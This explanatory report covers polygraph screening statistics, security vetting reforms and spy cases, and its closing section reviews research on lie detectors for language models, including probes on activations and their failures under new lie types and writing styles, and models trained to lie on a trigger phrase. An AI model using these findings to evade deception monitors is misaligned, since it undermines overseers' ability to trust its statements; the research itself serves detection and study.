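Improving the test's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 cuts the index to about a sixth. Testing a group in which half the people are guilty, instead of 1 in 1,000, cuts it to about a thousandth. This may help explain why polygraph examiners and their critics disagree so strongly. An examiner who has worked on criminal cases may have seen that most people who failed the test were guilty, and may reasonably trust the method. But the examiner can infer little from those cases about how often a failed screening test is right.

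Some groups fall in between. The National Research Council gave the example of interrogators trying to identify al-Qaeda members among several hundred detainees from Afghanistan. If 1 in 10 were members, the 0.80 test would flag about two innocent people for each member it caught, which investigators could probably manage.

The Webster commission on FBI security recommended polygraphs only for staff who could do the most harm, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. Testing fewer people would reduce the total number of false positives. But as the National Research Council pointed out, each loyal person tested would face the same risk as before. Someone who failed would be more likely to be a spy only if the chosen group contained a larger share of spies than the staff as a whole.

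### Choosing a threshold

Agencies appeared to choose friendly thresholds, which flag few people. The National Research Council cited a Defense Department report on 8,784 screening tests, in which only 290 people, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or revealed substantive information. If a test flags 3 percent of people and nearly everyone tested is loyal, the model implies that it catches 48 percent of spies with an accuracy index of 0.90 and 25 percent with an index of 0.80. In 2002 the FBI's director said that fewer than 1 percent of the 700 staff tested after Hanssen's arrest still had unresolved results. A test that flagged 1 percent would catch 30 percent of spies with an index of 0.90 and 13 percent with an index of 0.80.

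Setting the threshold so that the test flags many people also does harm. According to the Webster commission, the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in practice suspended, some for years, and morale suffered badly. When more people are under suspicion, investigators have less time for each and are more likely to miss the few real spies.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly rejecting an applicant for a baggage screener job does less harm than wrongly removing an experienced nuclear physicist, so an agency can be more suspicious of the applicant. It also has reason to be more suspicious when a job gives access to secrets whose disclosure could do great damage. Still, the National Research Council advised against trying to calculate the right balance. Nobody could reliably estimate the likely numbers,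 and there was no common scale for comparing damaged morale with a slightly better chance of catching a spy.

The National Research Council found little awareness among officials that setting the threshold was a decision, and suspected that examiners sometimes changed it without realising. An examiner can follow the official scoring rules exactly but keep the session relaxed, so that fewer people react strongly enough to fail. If Ames's examiner in 1986 really was "too chummy", the effect may have been much the same as choosing a more lenient threshold.

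### What a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that loyal people pass more often than spies do. Its effect is easiest to calculate with odds, which compare the chance that someone is a spy with the chance that they are not:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{false positive rate}}$$

The fraction is the share of spies who pass divided by the share of loyal people who pass. Under the suspicious threshold in the example, 20 percent of spies and 84 percent of loyal employees pass, so a pass cuts the odds that someone is a spy to about a quarter of what they were. Under the friendly threshold, 80 percent of spies and 99.6 percent of loyal employees pass, so a pass cuts the odds only to about four-fifths of what they were.

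| Chance of being a spy before the test | After passing with a suspicious threshold | After passing with a friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (an ordinary employee) | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,245 |
| 1 in 30 (a suspect) | About 1 in 120 | About 1 in 37 |

An ordinary employee who passes is almost certainly loyal, but that was already true before the test. The result matters more for a suspect. If a secret leaks and one of the 30 people who knew it is a spy, any of them who passes under the suspicious threshold is still about eight times as likely to be a spy as an ordinary employee who has never taken a test. A pass under the friendly threshold hardly changes the chance that the person is a spy.

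The CIA investigators took Ames's pass on his second polygraph as clearing him, but even a pass on a better test should have left him under suspicion. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among officials at several agencies that a pass "cleared" a person. An agency that sets a more lenient threshold for passing will clear more people this way, with less reason to do so.

A friendly threshold makes a failed test more informative. For the suspect with a 1 in 30 chance of being a spy, failing raises that chance to about 1 in 7 under the suspicious threshold and to nearly 2 in 3 under the friendly one. However, the second figure relies on the far edge of the bell curve, where the model is least reliable.

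### When a second test helps

Mammograms flag many women who do not have cancer, and biopsies then identify most of those who do. In this kind of serial testing, the first test is cheap and catches most real cases, while the second is more accurate but too expensive or invasive to give to everyone.

Suppose an agency could give the 1,606 employees flagged under the suspicious threshold a second test, comparable to a biopsy, that caught 90 percent of spies and wrongly flagged 1 percent of loyal people. It would flag about 7 of the 8 spies and 16 of the 1,598 loyal employees. Nearly a third of the people still under suspicion would be spies, and the agency could investigate all 23 thoroughly. But the 2 spies who had passed the first test would never take the second, which would also clear about 1 of the 8 spies the first had caught.

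The National Research Council knew of no such test for spies, which left only detailed investigation. The CIA spent a year investigating one innocent officer in 1988, so it could hardly have done the same for 1,600 people.

One alternative is to retest everyone who fails the polygraph. How much this helps depends on whether the two tests make independent errors, meaning that a loyal person who fails the first is no more likely than any other loyal person to fail the second. If the errors are independent, a second polygraph with the same threshold would flag about 256 of the 1,598 loyal employees and about 6 of the 8 spies who failed the first. That would be a real improvement, but it would still flag more than 40 loyal people for each spy.

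But many polygraph errors probably have lasting causes. A loyal employee who panics at the word "espionage" in one test may well panic again in the next, and a spy who stays calm once may stay calm again. If every error repeated, the second test would flag the same 1,606 people and the agency would learn nothing from it. The truth presumably lies between these extremes, but the National Research Council reported that there had been little research on whether repeating a comparison-question test gives the same result.

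Repeating a test can also clear a spy if the agency accepts the second result and disregards the first, as the CIA did with Ames in 1991. Clearing anyone who passes a retest helps loyal employees who were frightened the first time, but it also gives every spy another chance to pass.

Regular tests over many years give a spy more chances to be flagged, because a single failure is enough to raise suspicion. The National Research Council considered a case in which Hanssen took three tests during his 15 years of spying. At the FBI's low rate of unresolved results, three independent tests would have had about a 34 percent chance of flagging him at least once if their accuracy index was 0.80, and about a 66 percent chance if it was 0.90. Both figures would be lower if the tests tended to make the same errors. Even if a test had flagged him, many other people would have had the same result, and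 investigators would have needed other evidence to single him out.

A different kind of evidence is therefore usually more useful than another polygraph. An employee's nerves do not affect his bank deposits, so financial records can correct a polygraph's mistakes, as they did for the innocent officer in 1988. They may also expose a spy who can control his reactions but cannot explain his income. They would have revealed little about Ana Montes, however, because she did not spy for money.

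Even separate checks lose much of their value if the people making them know each other's results. The National Research Council made this point about examiners who score the same chart. Their mistakes tend to cancel out when they score it independently, but if each sees the previous score first, they will agree more often and their joint verdict will probably be less accurate.

An agency could also run the other check first, so that fewer loyal people take the polygraph. If investigators used access records to narrow 10,000 employees to 30, one of them a spy, the suspicious threshold in the example would flag about 6 loyal people for each spy it caught, instead of about 200. The National Research Council found no research on whether the polygraph is more useful early or late in a series of checks.

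## Polygraphs and vetting after the 2003 report

The Department of Energy had paid for the National Research Council's study, and Congress had ordered it to take the results into account when it wrote a new polygraph rule. In April 2003 the department nevertheless proposed to keep its screening programme, and it took another three years to change its policy.

### The Energy Department changes its mind

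Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham justified keeping the programme by citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. He also argued that the department used a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, as the National Research Council had advised. Most people who commented on the plan opposed it, and managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. Two senators from New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, also objected. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jeff Bingaman warned that an inaccurate test could give officials a false sense of confidence, and Pete Domenici called the system "too much an affront".

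In September 2003 the deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told Congress that he had recommended cutting the number of employees covered from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The formal proposal of January 2005 kept compulsory tests for intelligence staff and others with regular access to the most sensitive secrets, and added random tests for a small share of about 6,000 more employees.

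The department defended the remaining tests by claiming that the National Research Council had objected only to decisions based solely on polygraph results. But the Council had found the test too inaccurate to rely on in employee screening at all, and its advice about following up failed tests was for agencies that insisted on screening anyway. Only one of the ten sources that commented on the new proposal supported it.

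The final rule, published as the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), took effect on 30 October 2006. It ended general screening without a specific cause. Applicants for certain high-risk jobs now had a counterintelligence evaluation, repeated every five years for people already in those jobs, which began with a review of the person's security file. The department would require a polygraph only if:

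- the evaluation raised questions about foreign connections;
- the employee was to work on another agency's activities and that agency required a test;
- the department was lending the employee to an agency that asked for one;
- the employee came up in a random selection; or
- the department was investigating a specific incident.

The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–07. Some would still face ordinary screening tests, given to employees who were not suspected of anything but had been picked at random or were about to join a CIA project. The department kept the random tests because the National Research Council thought they would deter people better than predictable ones. The department said it could not drop the polygraph altogether because Congress had ordered it to create a new polygraph programme.

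The main improvement was that investigators now checked records first, then tested people whose foreign connections needed explaining. If that group contains a larger share of spies than the whole workforce, someone who fails the test is more likely to be a spy. The department did not show that this was so, and a spy like Ana Montes, who had no suspicious money and kept her Cuban contacts secret, might never have been tested. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

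### Why other agencies kept testing

No law required the intelligence agencies to do the same. Since 1988 the Employee Polygraph Protection Act has barred most private employers from screening job applicants with polygraphs, but Congress exempted the government's workforce and many of its contractors.

The agencies' reasons for testing predated the 2003 report. The CIA cited classified research, which it said showed the polygraph was accurate enough. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did not examine that research in its 1983 review of the subject. The National Research Council later asked federal agencies for classified studies of countermeasures and received none. Nobody outside the government can check the evidence, though it may be good.

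The National Security Agency had a different reason: according to the Congressional Research Service, the 1983 review found that the agency's adjudicators cared more about what people admitted during the session than about the test result. An agency can hold this view and still accept everything the National Research Council wrote about accuracy. But the polygraph may have little to do with the admissions. In 2017 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general criticised Customs and Border Protection for spending millions of dollars on polygraphs for applicants who had already disclosed disqualifying conduct, in some cases during the interview before the test. An ordinary interviewer could presumably have obtained those admissions too.

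The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, argued that screening should be about as accurate as specific-incident testing because the instrument records the same bodily reactions in both. This argument does not address the National Research Council's main objection, which was that screening questions are vague.

Some agencies expanded their testing. In 2008 the Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening tests and began hiring contractors to run them. It also planned to give handheld lie detectors to troops in Afghanistan. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who had chaired the National Research Council's committee, called the use of such devices by untrained personnel "a mockery of what we advocated".

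Congress also paid $500,000 for a study of research into alternatives. The study found little theory linking human reactions to deception and no standard way of comparing techniques. It suggested that researchers would benefit from more data on real security breaches. Congress had also asked for a recommendation on which agencies should do the work, but the study did not make one.

### The argument over accuracy since 2003

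Researchers kept studying the comparison-question test, mostly as a tool for criminal investigations. Supporters claimed that it was at least 90 percent accurate and that the National Research Council's own analysis supported them. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the newer work in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* and rejected both claims. They concluded that the quality of the research had hardly improved and that the 2003 verdict still stood: the test does better than chance, but nobody knows its error rate.

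Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions. About 43 percent of the datasets appeared too late for the National Research Council to use. The team included weak studies to test whether the problems of method that critics had raised affected the results. The average result was 0.69.

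That figure does not mean that examiners were right 69 percent of the time. It is a correlation between the truth and the examiner's verdict. The researchers coded each guilty person as −1 and each innocent person as +1. They coded a verdict of deceptive as −1, inconclusive as 0 and truthful as +1. A perfect test would score 1, and a test whose verdicts had nothing to do with the truth would score 0. If the two groups are the same size and examiners do equally well with both, the formula reduces to:

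$$r = \frac{c - w}{\sqrt{c + w}}$$

Here c is the share of people judged correctly and w is the share judged wrongly. Suppose examiners judge 77 percent of people correctly and 12 percent wrongly, and call the other 11 percent inconclusive. The formula gives 0.65 divided by 0.943, or 0.69. Those examiners would be right in about 87 percent of the cases they decided. In the 11 studies closest to the median, the actual figure was 86 percent.

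An inconclusive result lowers the correlation, but by less than an error does. If the examiners in the example had marked the 12 percent of cases they got wrong as inconclusive, the correlation would have been 0.88.

Individual datasets also varied widely around the average, from 0.10, barely better than guessing, to 0.99. Chance explained very little of this variation, and the study features the team examined did not explain most of it. Honts and colleagues warned against concluding that all tests of this kind are highly accurate.

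### Confessions and stakes

The two sides disagree most about how far to trust field studies, in which the suspects are real and researchers have to decide afterwards who was guilty. They nearly always rely on confessions, which the polygraph itself may have helped to produce. Critics point out that even a machine that flagged suspects at random could seem perfectly accurate by this measure if police interrogated only the people it flagged.

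Honts and colleagues called the uniform methods of the field studies disturbing, but they doubted that confessions had distorted the results much. They cited two studies in which examiners instead tested pairs of people whose accounts conflicted, and researchers estimated accuracy from the pattern of results. Those studies scored 0.72 and 0.80, against a field average of 0.71. If confessions had greatly inflated the other studies' scores, these two should have scored lower. But two studies are limited evidence, and researchers dispute their method.

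The meta-analysis also addressed an old complaint that volunteers in a mock crime have too little at stake. Experiments with no reward or punishment averaged 0.61, those with one averaged 0.65, and tests with real consequences averaged 0.76. The researchers took this as evidence that laboratory studies slightly underestimate how well the test works on real suspects.

The group with real consequences consisted almost entirely of field studies, which depend on confessions. Higher stakes may have made the test more accurate in that group, or confessions may have made it look more accurate. Experiments can separate the two explanations because the researchers knew who was guilty. Among experiments alone, the effect of motivation was not statistically significant.

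Neither paper establishes how accurate screening is, because Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed forensic testing, and Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment screening tests from their analysis. Even the favourable result converts to an accuracy index of about 0.91, which would still be too low for screening. The test failed in the National Research Council's example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees, which assumed an index of 0.90.

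Honts and colleagues sharply criticized how some agencies use the test. At a criminal trial in 2016, an FBI agent who taught at the government's polygraph school testified that the bureau's policy was to avoid missing guilty people, with almost no concern for false positives. The policy treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts had calculated from government data that 83 percent of innocent people tested under this policy would be interrogated afterward. By contrast, agencies seemed to use lenient thresholds when screening their own staff.

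### From five-year checks to continuous vetting

The larger change since 2003 has been in record checks. Ames could deposit hundreds of thousands of dollars between reinvestigations because nobody checked his finances until the next one was due or a colleague complained. In March 2018, officials from the White House budget office, the intelligence community, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform meant to replace periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting.

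DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists seven kinds of alert: terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility for a clearance. Computers check government and commercial databases. When a check produces an alert, DCSA staff confirm that the record belongs to the right person and matters enough to pursue. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps their clearance. Sometimes the agency helps the employee deal with the problem, such as a debt, before it gets worse.

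The Pentagon had enrolled all its clearance holders in the system by the autumn of 2021. At first the system covered only crime, terrorism and eligibility, according to Federal News Network, and DCSA added financial, travel and public records later. DCSA's director at the time, William Lietzau, told Stars and Stripes (2021) that investigators would now learn of a drink-driving charge the next day. Under the old system, they might not have learned of it for years.

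Applied to Ames, the checks would probably have caught some of the warning signs and missed others:

| Warning sign | Would automated checks probably show it? |
|---|---|
| Cash deposits of about $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986 | Yes, because banks reported them to the Treasury |
| Deposits kept below $10,000 | Perhaps, if a bank reported the pattern as suspicious |
| A $540,000 house with no mortgage | Perhaps, if someone compared the purchase with his salary |
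| Monthly card bills of $20,000 to $30,000 | Probably not, because a credit check in 1990 found nothing unusual |
| A Swiss bank account | No |
| Unreported meetings with a Soviet diplomat | No |
| Colleagues' distrust and an unlocked safe | No |

Ames's large deposits are the best argument for the reform. An alert could have reached the CIA in 1985, four years before a colleague mentioned the money, and Ames would have had to explain the cash before he spent years building a cover story. Credit checks are good at finding people who cannot pay their bills, so they are less useful against a successful spy like Ames, who could pay his.

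But an alert only helps if someone follows it up, which the CIA failed to do when the Treasury's information about Ames arrived in 1990. An automated system would have delivered the information sooner, though the office receiving it might have been just as busy. It might also have flagged an innocent officer whose spouse had inherited money.

Hanssen's savings account might have attracted attention too, if his bank had found the deposits suspicious. His searches for his own name in the FBI's case system would not have, because none of DCSA's seven categories covers what employees do on classified computers. Agencies monitor that separately. The system would have flagged almost nothing about Montes, who did not spy for money.

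### What the audits found in 2026

Officials have delayed the completion of Trusted Workforce 2.0 from the end of September 2026 to 2028, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The main cause was the computer system meant to support the reform. The Pentagon expected to complete the system in 2019, but by 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it was meant to replace. It now expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. In the meantime, agencies are using older systems for continuous vetting.

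Czyz also reported that the number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Some of the increase came from enrolling more people. Most alerts concern problems like debts and arrests, which matter to an employer whether or not the person is a spy, so they are not false positives in the way that a loyal employee's failed polygraph is. But as with polygraphs, spies would account for very few of the people flagged. If 100 of the roughly 400,000 alerts in a year concerned real spies, which seems a high guess, there would be about 4,000 other alerts for each one.

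The number of unfinished background investigations at DCSA fell for more than a year, then rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in the spring of 2026. In its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, attributed the rise partly to continuous vetting alerts, which create follow-up work.

DCSA formally ended the old system of periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, though it would finish those already ordered. Everyone in a national security job had been enrolled in continuous vetting by January 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). Only 54 percent of other federal workers in positions of public trust were enrolled by mid-2026. The Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements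 to continuous vetting were late.

Outsiders have trouble judging how well the system works, partly because the records are bad. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to oversee seven agencies, and found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete. The figure for continuous vetting was 86 percent. The Performance Accountability Council's quarterly report covers enrolment, speed and missed deadlines, but has no figures on how many alerts revealed a serious threat or turned out to be harmless. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a false positive rate for the new system, just as nobody can for the old one.

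Ending reinvestigations may also have a drawback. In 1991, Ames's colleagues told the background investigator about doubts that were not in any database. If agencies now interview colleagues only after an automated alert, they may not hear such doubts about someone whose records are clean.

### Three later cases

Manuel Rocha worked for Cuba for decades while rising through the State Department. He served on the National Security Council staff from 1994 to 1995 and as ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. The Justice Department's *Former US Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged* called his work for Cuba one of the longest-lasting infiltrations of the American government. The FBI confirmed its suspicions by sending an undercover employee to meet him, long after he had left the State Department. He pleaded guilty in April 2024, and a judge immediately sentenced him to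 the maximum 15 years in prison, according to the Justice Department (2024).

Rocha resembles Montes more than Ames. He had to keep a security clearance for decades, and whatever checks he underwent did not stop him. The public record does not show that large unexplained payments exposed him, so it is hard to say what a financial alert would have found. His plea deal required him to cooperate with investigators but left many questions about his spying unanswered, as WLRN's *Manuel Rocha sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) noted.

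Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, in an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later received a 15-year sentence. The Pentagon had already enrolled its cleared workforce in continuous vetting, so he was presumably being monitored while he was leaking. But there was little for the vetting to detect, because he had no foreign handler and was not selling the documents.

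The people around him had seen much more. According to Justice Department court filings, his superiors caught him taking notes from classified material in September 2022 and later warned him to stop looking for intelligence unrelated to his job. In early 2023 a colleague saw him doing it again, but he kept his access throughout. Prosecutors also revealed that local police had once refused him a firearms licence because of threatening remarks he made at school. When he applied again, he cited his trusted government position as evidence that he could be trusted with a gun.

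Nathan Laatsch was a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division, which exists to stop employees from betraying secrets. In March 2025 he emailed an offer of classified information to what he believed was a friendly foreign government, because he disagreed with the Trump administration's values. The FBI received a tip about the email, and an agent posing as a foreign official replied.

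Laatsch copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk and carried the pages out, sometimes hidden in his clothing. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025), he wanted foreign citizenship in return and said he did not need "material compensation". ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reported that he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026.

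Laatsch's handwritten notes left no trace in printer or download logs, and his political anger did not appear in any of the records that DCSA checks. Many loyal employees also disliked the administration, so treating such opinions as a warning sign would have flagged many innocent people. Laatsch was exposed because he needed to find a buyer, a risk Ames and Hanssen also took when they approached Moscow's officials. Polygraphs and credit checks are of little help in detecting such approaches, but an agency with good sources among foreign services can learn of them.

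These cases are no more representative than the older list of spies, because nobody announces when an early alert about debt prevents spying. They do show that someone with clean records can still commit a serious betrayal.

### Polygraphs in leak inquiries

In 2025 several departments used polygraphs to look for people who had talked to reporters. That March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff ordered an inquiry into leaks and said it could include polygraphs. The Department of Homeland Security gave employees polygraphs to find the sources of leaks about immigration operations. In July the New York Times reported that the FBI had asked some employees during polygraphs whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. The Washington Post reported in October that the Pentagon was drafting plans for random polygraphs and stricter secrecy agreements covering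 more than 5,000 people.

Some leak inquiries suit the polygraph better than ordinary screening does. If a newspaper prints a memo's contents, the examiner can ask specifically about that memo, and investigators can test only its recipients. The share of guilty people in that group is much higher than in the whole workforce. A failed test is still weak evidence if dozens of people had the memo, and the leaker may have got it from someone who was not on the list.

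Random tests with general questions about talking to the press have none of these advantages. Employees may disagree about what counts as an unauthorised contact, since many officials speak to reporters as part of their work. Random tests might deter people from leaking, but also from reporting wrongdoing.

The question about criticising Patel would not be a useful test for leakers even if the lie detector were perfectly accurate. Criticising a director is not a breach of security, and a truthful yes would not show that the employee had leaked anything.

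According to GAO, an executive order makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for consistent polygraph policy in clearance decisions across the government. A person's chance of being tested still depends heavily on where they work. An Energy Department scientist may never take a polygraph, while a colleague lent to an intelligence agency may have to pass one before starting.

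## Lie detectors built for language models

Researchers have also built lie detectors for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Some work by asking the model questions after it has answered, and others by measuring the calculations inside it. Both kinds can often detect when a model is following an instruction to lie. They do much worse on lies unlike the ones in their training data, and researchers often can't be sure that the model was lying.

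### What counts as a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a model's statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may just be wrong. Language models often make such errors, which researchers call hallucinations.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, attribute a belief to a system to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour. This leaves open whether a language model has beliefs in the human sense. To tell lies from errors, researchers usually ask the model the same question in different settings, such as what the capital of Australia is. If the model answers Canberra whenever it has no reason to mislead anyone, but Sydney when its instructions give it one, they label the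 second answer a lie. If it answers Sydney every time, they treat it as an error.

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This differs from lying, because a model that lies at a user's request may have no aim of its own, and a model can also deceive without lying by leaving out something important. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, point out that a lie detector assesses only what a model asserts. Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, such as a model hiding a dangerous ability during a test, but they mostly study simpler lies because those are much easier to produce.

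### Questioning the model after it answers

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, introduced a detector that asks the model questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Cooney and colleagues built their version in five steps:

1. Give the model science questions, along with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that tells it either to be honest or to lie. Keep only the questions that it answers correctly without those instructions.
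2. After each answer, ask the same 50 yes-or-no questions about other things.
3. For each of the 50, record how much more likely the model is to reply yes than no.
4. Train a classifier to tell from those 50 numbers whether the model had just lied.
5. Set the threshold so that the detector flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions.

The method presumably works because a model that is deceiving someone answers other questions a little differently. In the original study, the method had an accuracy index of 0.76 on goal-directed lies.

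A simpler approach is to ask the model whether it lied. Hopkins and colleagues tried this on examples from 12 settings designed to make models lie. The largest model they report on, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99. The smaller Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves.

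The near-perfect scores may overstate how well the method works. Some settings included explicit instructions to lie, which any detector that can read them could easily spot. Another language model, GPT-5, also assigned the final labels after reading the conversations and background information, so Qwen's high score may partly reflect that two large models interpret a conversation in the same way.

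Hopkins and colleagues then gave Gemma models further training in answering the question. This raised the accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training. On other types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without the further training.

### Reading the model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that such methods are more promising than monitoring a model's output, which a deceptive model could make look innocent.

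The earliest probes, from around 2023, learned to separate true statements from false ones. Some misclassified statements when researchers added a "not" to them. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead trained a probe to detect the intention to deceive, using a method that most later studies have copied or adapted.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how they train the probe. They insert a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, into a conversation as if the model had written it. They do this once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They ignore the last five tokens, so the training data includes "The blue whale is the..." but not the words that make the statement true or false. They average the activations of the remaining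 tokens at one layer, then train the probe to identify which instruction preceded the statement.

The probe's formula is:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, with w and b learned in training. The product w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ converts w · h + b into a number between 0 and 1.

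Suppose a model has only three activations, and training produces the weights 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −1.4. A response with activations of 0.9, −0.4 and 1.5 gives a weighted sum of 1.08 + 0.20 + 1.20, or 2.48. Adding the constant leaves 1.08, which σ converts to a score of 0.75. A second response, with activations of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, has a weighted sum of 0.34 and a score of 0.26.

The probe therefore ranks the first response as more deceptive. But if the threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary answers were 0.8, the probe would flag neither response. A score of 0.75 also doesn't mean there is a 75 percent chance that the response is a lie, because half the training examples were deceptive and most real answers are not.

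Small decisions about the threshold can greatly change the results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had calculated the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the lies in a role-playing test.

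### New kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues created Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The models wrote the lies themselves, whereas the probes learned from statements that researchers had scripted for the models.

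The benchmark has seven datasets. In some, the model lies because its instructions tell it to, or because it is playing a stock trader questioned about an illegal deal. In others, it gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question or claims not to know the answer. The last two use models that researchers trained to lie, either about knowing the user's gender or whenever a certain kind of phrase appears.

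According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did little better than guessing at the 1 percent threshold on most of the datasets. A language model that read the conversations was the best detector overall, but it could not detect false claims of ignorance about dangerous questions, because whether such a claim is a lie depends on what the model being tested knows. Among the benchmark's own detectors, only a probe trained on the benchmark could detect these false claims.

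Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe at Llama's middle layer. It ranked these false denials well above honest answers, with an accuracy index of 0.94, but at the 1 percent threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies.

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether better training instructions would help. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5 percent. They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

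The standard probe had an average accuracy index of 0.689, with scores ranging from 0.374 to 0.984 across datasets. The best single replacement averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers picked after seeing the results, and a monitor in real use would have to pick beforehand. The researchers also tested the 16 specialised probes on artificial examples of the deception each was meant to detect, and 12 of them beat the standard probe.

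The same model's activations usually contained enough information to do far better. When the researchers trained and tested a probe on different parts of the same dataset, its accuracy index was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But training such a probe requires labelled examples of the kind of lie it is supposed to catch, which nobody has for a new kind of deception.

The standard probe also raised false alarms about fiction and some honest answers. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before its crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been reacting to a conflict between the answer and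 the role.

### New writing styles

Probes can fail even when the lies stay the same and only the writing style changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes learned from answers to 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. On similar new answers, the probes had an accuracy index of at least 0.998.

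Kumar then told the models to write in eight other styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a child. The average accuracy index for the largest model fell to 0.485, no better than guessing. The larger models followed style instructions more closely, which probably removed the surface features that the probes had learned to use.

Probes trained on more varied data did much better, though the data was only part of the reason. Kumar added training examples in four of the styles and tested the new probes on the other four, where they scored 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the largest one. But the new probes for the largest model also used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921. Most of the improvement from 0.485 therefore seems to have come from the change of layer; the varied data added about 0.06.

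These results concern one kind of lie, a false answer given on instruction. Kumar did not report whether the new probes also worked better on other kinds. The original probes did badly when he tested them on kinds of lie missing from their training data, as the accuracy indices for the largest model show:

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on answers that contradict the model's beliefs |
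|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score far below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Retraining the probes at the best layer for the new kind of lie did not improve the average.

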